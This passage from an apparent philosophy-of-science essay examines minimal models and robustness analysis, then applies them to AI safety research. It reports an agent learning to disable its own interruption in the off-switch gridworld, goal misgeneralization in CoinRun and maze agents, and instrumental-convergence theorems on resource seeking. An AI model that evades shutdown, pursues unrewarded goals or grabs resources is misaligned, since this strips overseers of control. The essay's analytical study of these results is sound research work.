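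In 2022 Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff argued that the dispute rests on a misunderstanding about which possibilities are relevant. Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, a later conference abstract, takes them to claim that separating epistemic from objective possibility shows how minimal models justify claims about what is objectively possible for real targets. He finds a similar view in a 2021 paper by Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien. He replies that minimal models can't justify such claims by themselves, but allows that we may learn a good deal about what is possible from highly idealized models, including ones that leave out known causes. He would therefore give up the strictest definitions of a minimal model and continue the debate with more informative ones.

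Fumagalli has the stronger argument about objective possibility. Something can be epistemically possible for us simply because we are ignorant, so we need a further reason to think it could really happen. Sjölin Wirling looks for such a reason in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, which treats models as relevantly similar counterparts of real systems, so that what actually happens in the model is evidence of what could happen in the target. This is the kind of link between model and world that Fumagalli asks for.

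A model that doesn't resemble a city can still justify a change of mind in one case, which depends on why the person held the impossibility hypothesis. Suppose she believed that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice because she assumed that mild preferences always add up to mild patterns. The checkerboard is a counterexample to that assumption, so she has lost her reason for believing the hypothesis and should be less confident in it, even though she has no new information about cities. If she believed it because she had studied fifty segregated cities and found strong prejudice in every one, the checkerboard would give her much less reason to change her mind.

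## Robustness analysis as support for conclusions from false assumptions

One checkerboard is enough to refute the assumption that mild preferences always produce mild patterns. To draw a positive conclusion about cities, we also need a reason to think that the segregation doesn't come from the square board or the rule about the nearest vacancy. Modellers test this by changing the false assumptions and checking whether the result still holds, which is called robustness analysis. Several philosophers have argued, against Sugden, that robustness analysis can make a conclusion about the world more reliable.

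### Levins's proposal

The population biologist Richard Levins worried that a result from a simplified model might depend on the simplifications rather than on the biology. In 1966 he proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach 2018) quotes Levins's slogan that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

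Philosophers often illustrate this with Volterra's equations for predators and prey. If there are V prey and P predators, the populations change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey caught, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations stay constant when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. If populations are counted in thousands and r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, this happens at 10,000 prey and 10,000 predators.

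If someone spreads a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2, r falls to 0.8 and m rises to 0.7, so the populations balance at 14,000 prey and 8,000 predators. There are more prey than before, even though the poison kills them, because it also kills their predators. The Volterra principle is the general claim that a poison that harms both species increases the prey relative to the predators.

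In the equations, prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, which is false of every real species. We can replace rV with rV(1 − V/100), so that the prey stop multiplying at 100,000. The poison then moves the balance from 10,000 prey and 9,000 predators to 14,000 prey and 6,600 predators. The new assumption is also false, because real habitats don't have an exact, constant limit, but the principle still holds.

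In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg described robust theorems as conditional claims that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure common to the models is present. Such a theorem can be true even if no real system has that structure.

### Derivations and measurements

The philosopher William Wimsatt used "robustness" more broadly, for any result that people can detect by several different means, including instruments, experiments and derivations. For example, thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave about the same answer, and the physicist Jean Perrin argued from this that atoms exist. By contrast, biologists concluded that sample preparation had produced mesosomes, bag-shaped structures seen in early electron micrographs of bacteria, because the structures appeared with some preparation methods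 but not others.

Perrin's thirteen methods all involved real matter, and their answers could have disagreed if there were no atoms. The two derivations of the Volterra principle involve no observations of animals. They illustrate derivational robustness, in which the same result follows from the same substantive assumptions under different auxiliary assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend derivational robustness but agree that several independent sources of evidence provide much stronger support. They also accept that derivational robustness isn't confirmation if "confirmation" means testing a hypothesis against data.

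### Sugden's argument and the reply

We can check whether Schelling's result survives on a board of triangles, but Sugden argues that this is an induction from some models to others and "remains in the world of models". He considers extending the induction to the real world by treating the world as an immensely complicated model. If we can reason from a simple model to a slightly more complex one, perhaps we can continue step by step until we reach a real city. But the difference in complexity is so large that he advises great caution, and he turns to credibility for further support.

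Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, think this argument takes the idea of a model world too literally. On their view, a model is an argument that someone carries out with external aids such as equations, diagrams or computer programs. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it with pen and paper by multiplying single digits and adding the results. The answer may surprise them, although it was already implicit in the numbers. Similarly, a person running a model is only using it to work out what the assumptions imply, even though it can feel like experimenting on a new object.

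On this view, which we can call extended inference, there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a model. A model's parts have only the properties that the modeller gave them, unlike the materials in a real experiment, so any information about the world must enter through the assumptions, from observation or earlier research. How an imaginary city relates to Detroit is no further puzzle, because we only have to ask whether the assumptions are true of Detroit and whether the inference from them is reliable.

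Kuorikoski and Lehtinen divide the assumptions into two kinds. Substantive assumptions describe the mechanism of interest, and modellers hope they are roughly true of the target. Auxiliary assumptions make the derivation possible, and modellers don't claim they are true. In Schelling's model, the wish not to be heavily outnumbered is substantive and the square grid is auxiliary. Even if the mathematics is correct, the grid could lead us to a false conclusion about cities. If segregation also appears on other kinds of board, we have less reason to worry that the conclusion depends on the grid, so we can reasonably be more confident in it without having looked at a city.

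This seems right as a reply to Sugden. Comparing models gives us no new facts about cities, but it can show that an inference from facts we already had is reliable. An accountant who adds up the same receipts in a different order learns nothing new about the company's sales, but she has more reason to trust the total. The analogy is imperfect because she is checking for slips in arithmetic, whereas a modeller is checking for the effects of false assumptions.

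Kuorikoski and Lehtinen also argue that Sugden relies on robustness without acknowledging it. Schelling's checkerboard model leaves out, for example, that people in real cities live above one another in blocks of flats. The model's resemblance to real cities would hardly have convinced anyone if it had been unclear whether such differences affect the result. Schelling claimed, without proving it, that the shape of the board and the starting positions don't matter, and later researchers partly confirmed this. Their argument is a good explanation of why the model persuaded so many people, though those people may have been persuaded before anyone had checked whether its result was robust.

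### What robustness analysis requires

For robustness analysis to support a conclusion about a target, the alternative auxiliary assumptions should be false in different ways, though they needn't be more realistic than the originals. In a standard result from economics, firms cluster together when large-scale production is much cheaper than small-scale production, firms have strong market power, and transport costs are low. Some models assume that the cost of transport rises in proportion to distance, while others assume that part of the cargo melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Both assumptions include the realistic idea that distance is costly, but each adds a different falsehood. If clustering follows under either assumption, neither falsehood is likely to be responsible for the result.

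Robustness analysis differs from controlling a disturbance in an experiment. Experimenters need to know how air resistance affects a falling ball before they can correct for it, but modellers don't need to know how far the assumption that cargo melts in transit is from the truth. Often no single true assumption exists to replace a false one.

At least some of the substantive assumptions must also be true, or roughly true, of the target. Otherwise, as Kuorikoski and Lehtinen accept, robustness analysis cannot support a conclusion about it. If people in Detroit didn't care who their neighbours were, showing that Schelling's rule produces segregation on many kinds of board would not support a conclusion about segregation there.

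It isn't always obvious which assumptions are substantive. Akerlof's market for used cars is a useful test, because Kuorikoski and Lehtinen discuss it and take asymmetric information to have similar effects in widely differing circumstances. We saw that all the trade disappears when the worst car is worth nothing and comes back when it is worth $1,000. To see what happens in between, let qualities run evenly from a to $2,000. At a price p in that range, the average car on offer is worth (a + p)/2 to its owner and

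3(a + p)/4

to a buyer, which is at least p as long as p is no more than 3a. Competition among buyers pushes the price up to 3a. If 3a exceeds $2,000, every car is on offer, and the price settles at 3(a + 2,000)/4, which is what the average car is then worth to a buyer.

If the worst car is worth $200, cars worth up to $600 are sold, which is about 22% of them. If it is worth $400, half the cars are sold. Trade therefore collapses completely only when the worst car is worth exactly nothing. The weaker result, that the best cars stay off the market, holds over a wide range, until the worst car is worth about $667 and all the cars are sold.

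Akerlof presumably set the value of the worst car at zero for convenience, which would make it an auxiliary assumption. But the calculation shows that this value is part of the mechanism, so anyone applying the model to a real market needs evidence about it. A failure of robustness can be as informative as a success, since it identifies what we need to learn about the target. We can similarly ask whether the conclusions of the theorems about MDPs still follow when other decision rules replace optimality.

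### A worked example

Bayes's rule lets us estimate how strongly a series of successful robustness checks supports a result. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that the result comes from a model's substantive core and 0.5 that it is an artifact of some auxiliary assumption. Suppose also that a result from the core survives every change of auxiliary assumptions, while an artifact has a 0.3 probability of surviving any given change. These numbers are illustrative.

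If the changes are independent, an artifact survives n of them with probability 0.3ⁿ. Wimsatt used the same reasoning to argue that several imperfect means of detection are more reliable together than any of them is alone. After n successes, the probability that the result comes from the core is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ)

For three successes, the probability is 0.5/0.5135, or about 0.97. If the changes are fully dependent, an artifact that survives one survives them all, so three successes count only as much as one, and the probability is 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77.

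We also need the probability that the core is true of the target. Suppose this is 0.2 and doesn't depend on whether the result comes from the core. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the support this route provides for the result.

| Successful changes | Result comes from the core, independent changes | Result comes from the core, fully dependent changes | Support for the result in the target, independent changes |
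|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

Robustness analysis almost doubles the support for the result, but that support stays below 0.2 however many models we add. To raise it above 0.2 by this route, we need evidence that the core is true of the target. Even 0.19 is on the high side, because it assumes that nothing in the target counteracts the mechanism. But the result may also occur in the target for reasons unrelated to the model, such as discriminatory law in Detroit.

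The example also assumes that a single failure would rule out the core as the source of the result. In practice, modellers can often still derive a weaker result, as with the best cars in Akerlof's market.

### How often are the assumptions independent?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models in Levins's method cannot be independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption. If one model yields a result, we should expect the others to yield it too, since it may come from what they have in common. Requiring logical independence doesn't help either. A model in which animals mate at random contradicts one in which they choose similar mates, so the two are not logically independent.

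The worked example avoids part of this objection because it requires only that the errors be independent, so the models can share a core. But people who build models in the same field often share much more than the core, and an error in something they all share would remain after every change they make.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, conclude that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they consider a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They doubt that modellers' assumptions are often independent. Modellers may choose alternative assumptions because these lead to the desired theorem, and a field's usual modelling tools may all produce the same result. They also point out that some false assumptions always remain untested. For example, the ecologist Henry Horn, who modelled how the mix of trees in a forest changes over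 time, checked whether his result depended on new trees immediately replacing dead ones, but left other false assumptions unchanged.

Another of their examples is a theorem about auctions. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half her valuation. The higher valuation is 2/3 on average, so the seller receives 1/3 on average. In an auction like New Zealand's, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid her full valuation, so the seller receives the lower valuation, which is also 1/3 on average. The seller's average revenue is the same in many kinds of auction, but not if the bidders' valuations are connected, as when both depend on how much oil lies under the same field.

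Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that everyone knows the theorem depends on unconnected valuations, so a careful user wouldn't apply it where valuations are connected. They treat the theorem as a baseline, like the theorem that gene frequencies stay constant when there is no selection or chance variation. This defends the method only for assumptions already known to matter. A theorem can hold under twenty changes to its assumptions and fail under the twenty-first, which may be the one that matters in the target.

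They also reject the demand that modellers replace every false assumption with a true one, because no model could meet it. A physicist who uses a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant is still representing gravity. Confidence comes in degrees, and it makes more sense to spend money testing a result that follows from fairly credible assumptions than one that follows from assuming cats are remotely controlled Martian robots. This argument is convincing, but it gives robustness the role of helping us decide what to test, which is close to the role in discovery that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova allow it.

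Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on the research community for independence. One modeller may have a limited set of tools and want her theorem to survive, but her rivals have an incentive to show where it fails. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that they don't know whether publication favours robust results and would only "wager the opposite". How hard rivals look for counterexamples depends a good deal on the field, and few will try very hard if they all hope for the same conclusion.

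They partly share the worry about common frameworks. We can add it to the worked example by supposing that, of the original 0.5 chance of an artifact, 0.1 comes from something all the models share. Such an artifact survives every change within the framework. Three independent successes then raise the probability that the result comes from the core to about 0.82 instead of 0.97, and no number of further successes can raise it above about 0.83. If researchers then obtain the result in a different framework, and any artifact has a 0.3 chance of surviving the move, the probability rises to about 0.94, so one model from outside the framework can provide more support than any number of new ones within it.

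Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman checked the Volterra principle in this way, deriving it from many versions of the equations and from simulations of individual animals. The simulations also need false assumptions, but these concern how each animal moves and hunts, whereas the equations treat each species as a single quantity. So the same mistake is unlikely to affect both.

### Eliminating rival explanations

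Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong requirement for robustness analysis. Two predator–prey models may differ only in whether the prey can hide, so if one gives a misleading result, the other probably does too. But comparing them is still useful to someone who suspects the result depends on the prey having nowhere to hide.

His alternative starts with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first thought the motion was peculiar to the large, cylindrical grains he was using, but pollen of other shapes moved too. He then ruled out a sexual drive in pollen as the cause, and he ruled out a vital force in living matter by testing powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Brown's experiments were very similar, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Perrin later used this evidence to argue that the motion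 came from invisible movements within the liquid.

On this account, a new model is useful if it can rule out a remaining rival explanation of the result. Suppose we assign probability 0.5 to the Volterra principle coming from the core, 0.3 to its being an artifact of unlimited prey growth, and 0.2 to its being an artifact of predators that never get full. Suppose also that an artifact disappears when we remove its source. If the principle survives in a model that limits prey growth, the probability that it comes from the core rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Another model with a different limit on prey growth adds nothing, because we have already eliminated that rival. A model whose predators get full could eliminate the remaining rival. Schupbach shows more generally that the gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results.

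This is better practical advice than asking for models that are as different as possible, because it directs modellers to the assumptions they have most reason to suspect. It can't help with a rival that nobody has thought of, and it works less well when models differ in many ways at once, as climate models do.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the account doesn't carry over from experiments to models as easily as Schupbach supposes. Movements in the liquid would explain why Brown saw the grains move, but segregation in Detroit can't explain why coins separate on a board. To explain why the models agree, we have to add that they are adequate, and not just by luck, for finding out whether the result holds in the target. If we have no other reason to believe this bridging premise, the models' agreement can't do much to establish it.

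Harris applies the objection to models with incompatible assumptions, such as two climate models that represent clouds differently but both predict more than 2°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If we think at most one treatment of clouds can be adequate, we can't explain the agreement by saying that both models are adequate. If we instead think the difference between the treatments doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, so their agreement doesn't rule anything out.

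Most modellers don't know whether such a difference matters. Harris argues that the account fails for them too, since it fails whether or not the difference matters. This step seems doubtful, because someone who is unsure gives some probability to both models being adequate and some to the prediction depending on how the first model represents clouds. When the second model makes the same prediction, that dependence becomes less likely, which is the kind of elimination Schupbach describes.

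Harris allows that agreement among models may still have some value. An investigator may know that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not who. If one person after another independently names the same suspect, the investigator should become more confident, because the witness is increasingly likely to be among those who have spoken. Similarly, as more models agree, it may become more likely that at least one of them is adequate. But unlike the investigator, who knows there is a witness in the room, modellers often don't know whether any of their models is adequate, or how much of the range of reasonable assumptions they have covered. Two climate models, for example, may differ in many respects and still treat clouds, the most uncertain part, in almost the same way.

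More recently, Lehtinen argues that robustness confirms a result indirectly, by strengthening its links with other evidence, and doesn't have to make a robust theorem highly probable. The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers find new evidence for the core, perhaps by observing something else that it implies, and their confidence that the core is true of the target rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Before any robustness analysis, this would raise the support for the result from 0.10 to 0.30. After three independent successes, the same evidence would raise that support from 0.19 to 0.58.

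## Models as fictions or artifacts, and toy environments with trained agents

Modellers often talk as if they were describing things, such as perfectly spherical planets or animals that live in complete isolation. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think that talk of model worlds is easy to take too literally. Philosophers who hold the fiction view accept the modellers' way of talking and compare model systems to the people and places in novels. Sugden used that comparison to explain why some models are credible, whereas these philosophers use it to address the more basic question of how a claim about a model can be true when the thing it describes doesn't exist.

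### The fiction view

In 2006 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that many model systems are imaginary things that would be concrete if they were real. No infinitely large population exists, but if one did, it would consist of animals rather than numbers. Frigg, in *Models and Fiction*, develops this idea using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children agree to count tree stumps as bears, the stumps are props and the agreement is a rule about what to imagine. A stump behind a bush is then a bear in the game, even if no child has found it yet. For Frigg, a model description is also a prop. When a textbook description begins with "consider" or "assume", readers are meant to imagine a situation without having to believe in it.

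On this account, a claim is true in a model if the description and the accepted rules together require us to imagine it. Some of these truths are stated in the description, and others follow from it. The usual description of the Newtonian solar system includes spherical planets and gravity but not elliptical orbits, which follow from the laws of mechanics. In Schelling's model, the description includes the rule for moving coins, and the separate blocks follow from it. Most of the work on a model is finding out what follows, and people can get this wrong, so a model isn't just whatever someone imagines. The rules also help to determine which model it is. If physicists apply classical mechanics and then quantum mechanics to the same description, different things follow, and Frigg counts two models.

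Frigg separates presenting an imagined system from claiming that it represents something real, its target. The second requires comparing the imagined system with the target, and he suggests comparing their properties rather than the objects themselves. Ecologists who find that real rabbits behave like the prey in a model are comparing two patterns of growth, only one of which needs to belong to actual rabbits. But Frigg leaves open how an imagined system represents its target, and calls explaining this a formidable task. In later work with James Nguyen, he proposed that users of a model need a key, like the key to a map, to convert features of the model into features they can ascribe to the target. A key for the checkerboard might convert blocks of pennies into neighbourhoods where most residents belong to one group.

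The key is a bridging premise under another name, and a user needs knowledge of cities to justify it. The fiction view describes the gap between model and target clearly but doesn't narrow it. On that view, a derivation supports only claims about the imagined system, and even a flawless proof adds no support for the key.

Adam Toon and Arnon Levy try to remove the gap by doing without the imagined system. In their version, a model description asks us to imagine something about the real system, as when a physicist imagines that the actual sun is a perfect sphere. Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, objects that this version has trouble with models that have no real target. This version also removes the distance between model and target that lets us ask how well one fits the other. An AI system that nobody has built yet is an awkward case for Toon and Levy, because there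 is no real system to imagine anything about.

Knuuttila has a different objection to the versions that keep the imagined system, which is that scientists can't inspect each other's imaginings. They share equations, diagrams and programs instead, and when they replace one kind of equation with another they often learn different things, even if they think they are imagining the same animals. It is also unclear how anyone could compare a property that nothing has with a property of real animals. In *Models and fictions in science*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) thinks the comparison with literature may help us understand how models resemble their targets, but he allows that it may be particularly difficult to say what scientific fictions are.

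Frigg answers that everyone who follows the same rules will imagine the same things. But he admits that the rules are hard to state, and that the two best-known proposals for literature give wrong results in science. For simulations, the objection seems right. Nobody can imagine how 138 counters will move on Schelling's board. People find out by moving the counters or running a program, and the imagined city contributes very little.

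### The artifactual view

Knuuttila's alternative is to treat a model as an artifact that someone builds to answer a question, with simplifications that make the question manageable. Her example in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* (2021) is a model that James Tobin built in 1970 in response to Milton Friedman. Friedman and his colleagues had found that changes in the money supply tend to come before changes in national income, and they took this as evidence that money drives income. Tobin built a model economy in which the money supply only responds to the needs of trade, and he found the same order of events. He said that he didn't believe in this economy, but had built it to find out whether Friedman's timing could arise without money being the cause.

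People learn from such an object by manipulating it, and what they can learn depends partly on what it is made of. Knuuttila illustrates this with the repressilator, a synthetic circuit that Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler designed in 2000, in which three genes form a ring and each represses the next. The equations predicted steady oscillations if the repression was tight enough. Elowitz and Leibler then put the circuit into *E. coli* bacteria, with a fluorescent protein so that they could see the oscillations. The bacteria oscillated, but noisily, and the timing and strength of the rhythm varied between cells.

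Other researchers built an electronic version of the circuit, which was easier to adjust. It kept a regular rhythm despite noise, and a group of these circuits could synchronize. But the researchers couldn't use it to explain why the bacteria failed to synchronize, because they didn't know how to relate electrical quantities to biochemical ones. Experiments on the bacteria could settle whether living cells would run the circuit, which the equations could not, because the bacteria had many properties that nobody had designed into them.

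Knuuttila thinks part of the justification for a model's results comes from the knowledge used to build it. The rest comes from other models, experiments and observations, and is usually inconclusive. Any claim that the model represents a particular target has to be "independently justified".

Sartori, in *Representation and Artefactualism*, places this approach in the antirepresentational camp. An obvious objection to that camp is that a scientist who draws a conclusion about a target from a model is using the model to stand for the target, and we still want to know what entitles her to do so. Justification comes from many sources, as it does in most of science, but knowing this doesn't help us tell a good inference from a bad one. Knuuttila can reply that there is no general answer and that we have to look at each case. This seems reasonable, and she at least indicates that we should look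 at which question someone built the object to answer and which of its parts are real.

### Three objects that are easy to confuse

AI researchers use real learning algorithms to train agents in toy environments, which are small simulated worlds. The simplest are gridworlds, where an agent moves from cell to cell on a board. People can easily confuse what researchers have proved about Markov decision processes (MDPs), what they have observed in a gridworld, and what a commercial system will do.

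| Object | The world | The learner | How we find out about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about all MDPs of a certain kind | Any world that fits the definition | None | Proof |
| A gridworld with a trained agent | Invented | Real | Running the training and observing the result |
| A deployed system | Real | Real | Tests before release and observation in use |

The middle row resembles a flight simulator. The aircraft is invented, but the trainee is a real pilot, so an instructor who watches her learns about a real person. This doesn't settle whether she would do the same in an actual storm. El Skaf and colleagues describe a dispute about whether computer simulations raise new philosophical problems or only the old ones about models. In either case, a simulation containing a trained agent is unusual because the agent itself isn't simulated.

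The program for a training run contains the learning algorithm itself, whereas Schelling's rule only describes people who move house. So if the algorithm produces some behaviour in a gridworld, we need no key to conclude that it can produce that behaviour, though we do need one to interpret the cells of the grid as anything else. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen could object that a training run is just a long computation, so its result was already implicit in the program. That is true, but it doesn't change what we can conclude about the algorithm.

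### The cell called "off switch"

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. It contains eight small environments, each built around one safety problem, such as avoiding side effects or behaving well when a supervisor is absent. In several of them, the reward the agent receives during training differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The researchers trained two existing algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which were not designed for these problems.

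In the off-switch environment, the agent has to reach a goal at the end of a corridor. One cell in the corridor interrupts it half the time, and an interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends. A button a little out of the way disables the interruption. The designers wanted agents that leave the button alone.

The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each time step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the route via the button takes 8. The direct route yields 44 if the agent isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −28. The route via the button always yields 42, so an optimal policy presses the button.

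A2C learned to press it, but Rainbow didn't. Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two algorithms learn. A2C adjusts its policy according to the rewards the policy actually collects, including those from interrupted runs. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates what each action is worth if the best available actions follow it. Q-learning treats an interruption as a step that leaves the agent in the same place, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the cell. If interruptions are ignored, the direct route is worth 44 and the detour 42, so there is no reason to take the detour.

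The designers stipulated the layout, the rewards, the 50% chance and the names. Nothing in this environment is switched off, and no human is trying to stop the agent. If we renamed the interrupting cell "mud" and the button "plank", the program would produce the same runs, and we would report that A2C learns to lay a plank across the mud. The experiment therefore shows that one standard algorithm takes a detour to remove an obstacle that reduces its reward and another doesn't, but it provides no evidence about off switches in particular.

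This is a discovery about the two algorithms, and we could not have made it from a theorem about optimal policies, because the optimal policy is the same whichever algorithm we use. In this grid, the optimal policy disables the interruption. One of the two learners behaved differently because of how it processes interrupted runs. To say anything about shutting down a larger system, we would need to know whether and how interruptions enter that system's training.

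### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) varies the environment rather than the algorithm. It uses CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, where the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested the agent without further training. It still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

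They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward was correct throughout, but on every training level, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward. The researchers stipulated this coincidence, so it isn't surprising that a policy could go wrong afterwards, but they couldn't stipulate which of the two behaviours would emerge. One might have guessed that the coin would be easier to learn, because it looks different from everything around it.

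The CoinRun result refutes an impossibility hypothesis that someone might well hold, that a competent agent given the correct reward throughout training will pursue what its designers rewarded. It does so more securely than Schelling's checkerboard could refute anything about cities. Sjölin Wirling's doubt about credible models doesn't arise for the learner in CoinRun, because the algorithm actually produced the behaviour, so the behaviour must be possible. The hypothesis would still be false even if a hundred teams had tried to make an agent misgeneralize and only one had succeeded.

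The number of teams would matter a lot if we wanted to know how often misgeneralization happens. Langosco and colleagues chose a game in which it was likely to occur, so we can't use the share of levels on which their agent ignored the coin to estimate how often ordinary training produces it. Their own experiments support this caution, since the agent went for the coin noticeably more often when they put it in a random place on as few as 2% of the training levels.

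The second result also supports a causal claim, which goes further than an existence claim. The researchers changed one feature of the training and kept the rest the same, so they could show that the lack of variety was a cause of the behaviour, at least for this algorithm in this game. Someone who changes the rule in Schelling's model learns what follows from a rule the modeller wrote, whereas the CoinRun researchers changed the levels and observed how a real learner responded.

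### Inside the maze network

"The agent pursued the wrong goal" is still a loose description, because an agent that runs to the end of a level may be heading for the end wall or may just move right whenever it can. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes, where a mouse gets its reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and found similar behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023), examined the internals of one of these networks.

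During the mouse's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead. Mini, Turner and colleagues looked for features of the maze that predicted where it would go. These included the number of steps between the cheese and the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner.

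They then found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. Each channel is a set of numbers inside the network. By changing these numbers, they could make the mouse head for some other squares as if the cheese were there, though they had only partial control. Such an intervention is better evidence than watching the mouse because it changes the suspected cause without changing the maze.

Mini, Turner and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. With enough ingenuity, someone could probably write a single reward function for which all of the mouse's movements are optimal. But reward functions that fit the training mazes can differ in every other maze, so the fit alone would not have helped anyone predict where this mouse would go. The result is a reason not to assume that training produces a policy with one goal, an assumption that comes naturally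 when starting from theorems about optimal policies. However, it comes from one small network, and other training might produce a more unified policy.

The fiction view and the artifactual view treat this case differently. In the fiction, there is a mouse that is hungry for cheese, or at least readers can hardly help imagining one. But the program contains no hunger. The researchers found the eleven channels, which are not part of the fiction, by taking apart the trained network, and this fits Knuuttila's artifactual account much better. The fiction is still useful for explaining the task, as long as nobody counts the hunger as a finding.

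### Work since 2025

Recent experiments have compared training methods and examined the agents' internal workings more closely. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether a different training objective would prevent behaviour like that in CoinRun. Standard training tries to maximize the average reward over levels. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end on 1% of levels, and a policy that always runs to that end earns a reward of 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.99, while a policy that always gets the coin averages 1. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce the policy that runs to the right-hand end.

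Their alternative uses regret, the difference between a policy's return on a level and the highest return any policy could get there. A minimax-regret method tries to minimize the largest regret. In the example, the wrong policy's largest regret is 1, no matter how rare the levels where it fails are, so even roughly minimizing the largest regret would rule it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also trained agents in gridworlds. Agents from standard training misgeneralized, and those trained with regret-based methods were more robust, though the methods didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

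The proof covers any policy that comes close enough to minimizing the largest regret, but it doesn't show that an algorithm will find one. In the experiments, existing algorithms did so only some of the time. Someone who had read only the proof would have expected too much from the algorithms, just as someone who knew only the optimal policy in the off-switch grid would have been wrong about how Rainbow would behave.

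In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some moves can't be undone, so thinking ahead helps. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. Bush and colleagues nevertheless found that the agent's network represented where the agent and the boxes would go later. When they altered these representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They concluded that the agent had learned to plan.

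This refutes another impossibility hypothesis, that such training can produce only reflexes. It also weakens one objection to idealized models of planning agents, since a trained network can contain something like a plan that nobody put there. But an agent that plans where to push boxes needn't have plans about anything else, and it has no opportunity to acquire any in Sokoban.

### From toy environments to larger systems

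Steel advised comparing a surrogate with its target at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Engineers adjust both a game-playing agent and a large commercial system in small steps according to a score on training data, and the score can't distinguish between two policies that do equally well on those data. The two systems share this important feature, but they differ in size, in what they have learned beforehand and in how varied their training is. The last difference is a particular concern because a little variety changed the outcome in the CoinRun experiments.

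An existence claim about a training method therefore applies to larger systems only in a weak form. We can't infer that a larger system has the goal its designers rewarded just because the system is competent and the reward was correct. We also can't conclude that it has some other goal, or estimate how likely that is. To find out, someone would have to identify two goals that the system's own training failed to separate, and then test the system in a situation where those goals lead to different behavior. For example, if engineers train a system only on tasks that a supervisor checks, doing the task well and satisfying the supervisor may earn the same reward throughout. The analogy with the coin gives the engineers a good reason to test the system on tasks where a poor answer would satisfy the supervisor, but only the test can show which goal the system has learned.

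## What the power-seeking theorems for optimal policies prove

Before anyone can test a system, people may try to predict some of its behavior from the fact that it pursues a goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics replied that it attributes human instincts to machines. Researchers have since tried to settle part of the dispute by proving versions of the thesis in formal models.

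### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and some actions require or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows the feasible strategy with the highest total utility across regions.

Suppose the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in one region. Let u be the highest total utility it can reach elsewhere without any extra resources. Suppose also that it could extract resources from the region without any lasting loss, and that these would let it reach more than u elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy includes extracting resources from that region. If the agent's utility does depend on the region, but the region's best and worst states differ by only Δ in utility, the same conclusion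 follows when the extra resources would let it reach more than u + Δ elsewhere.

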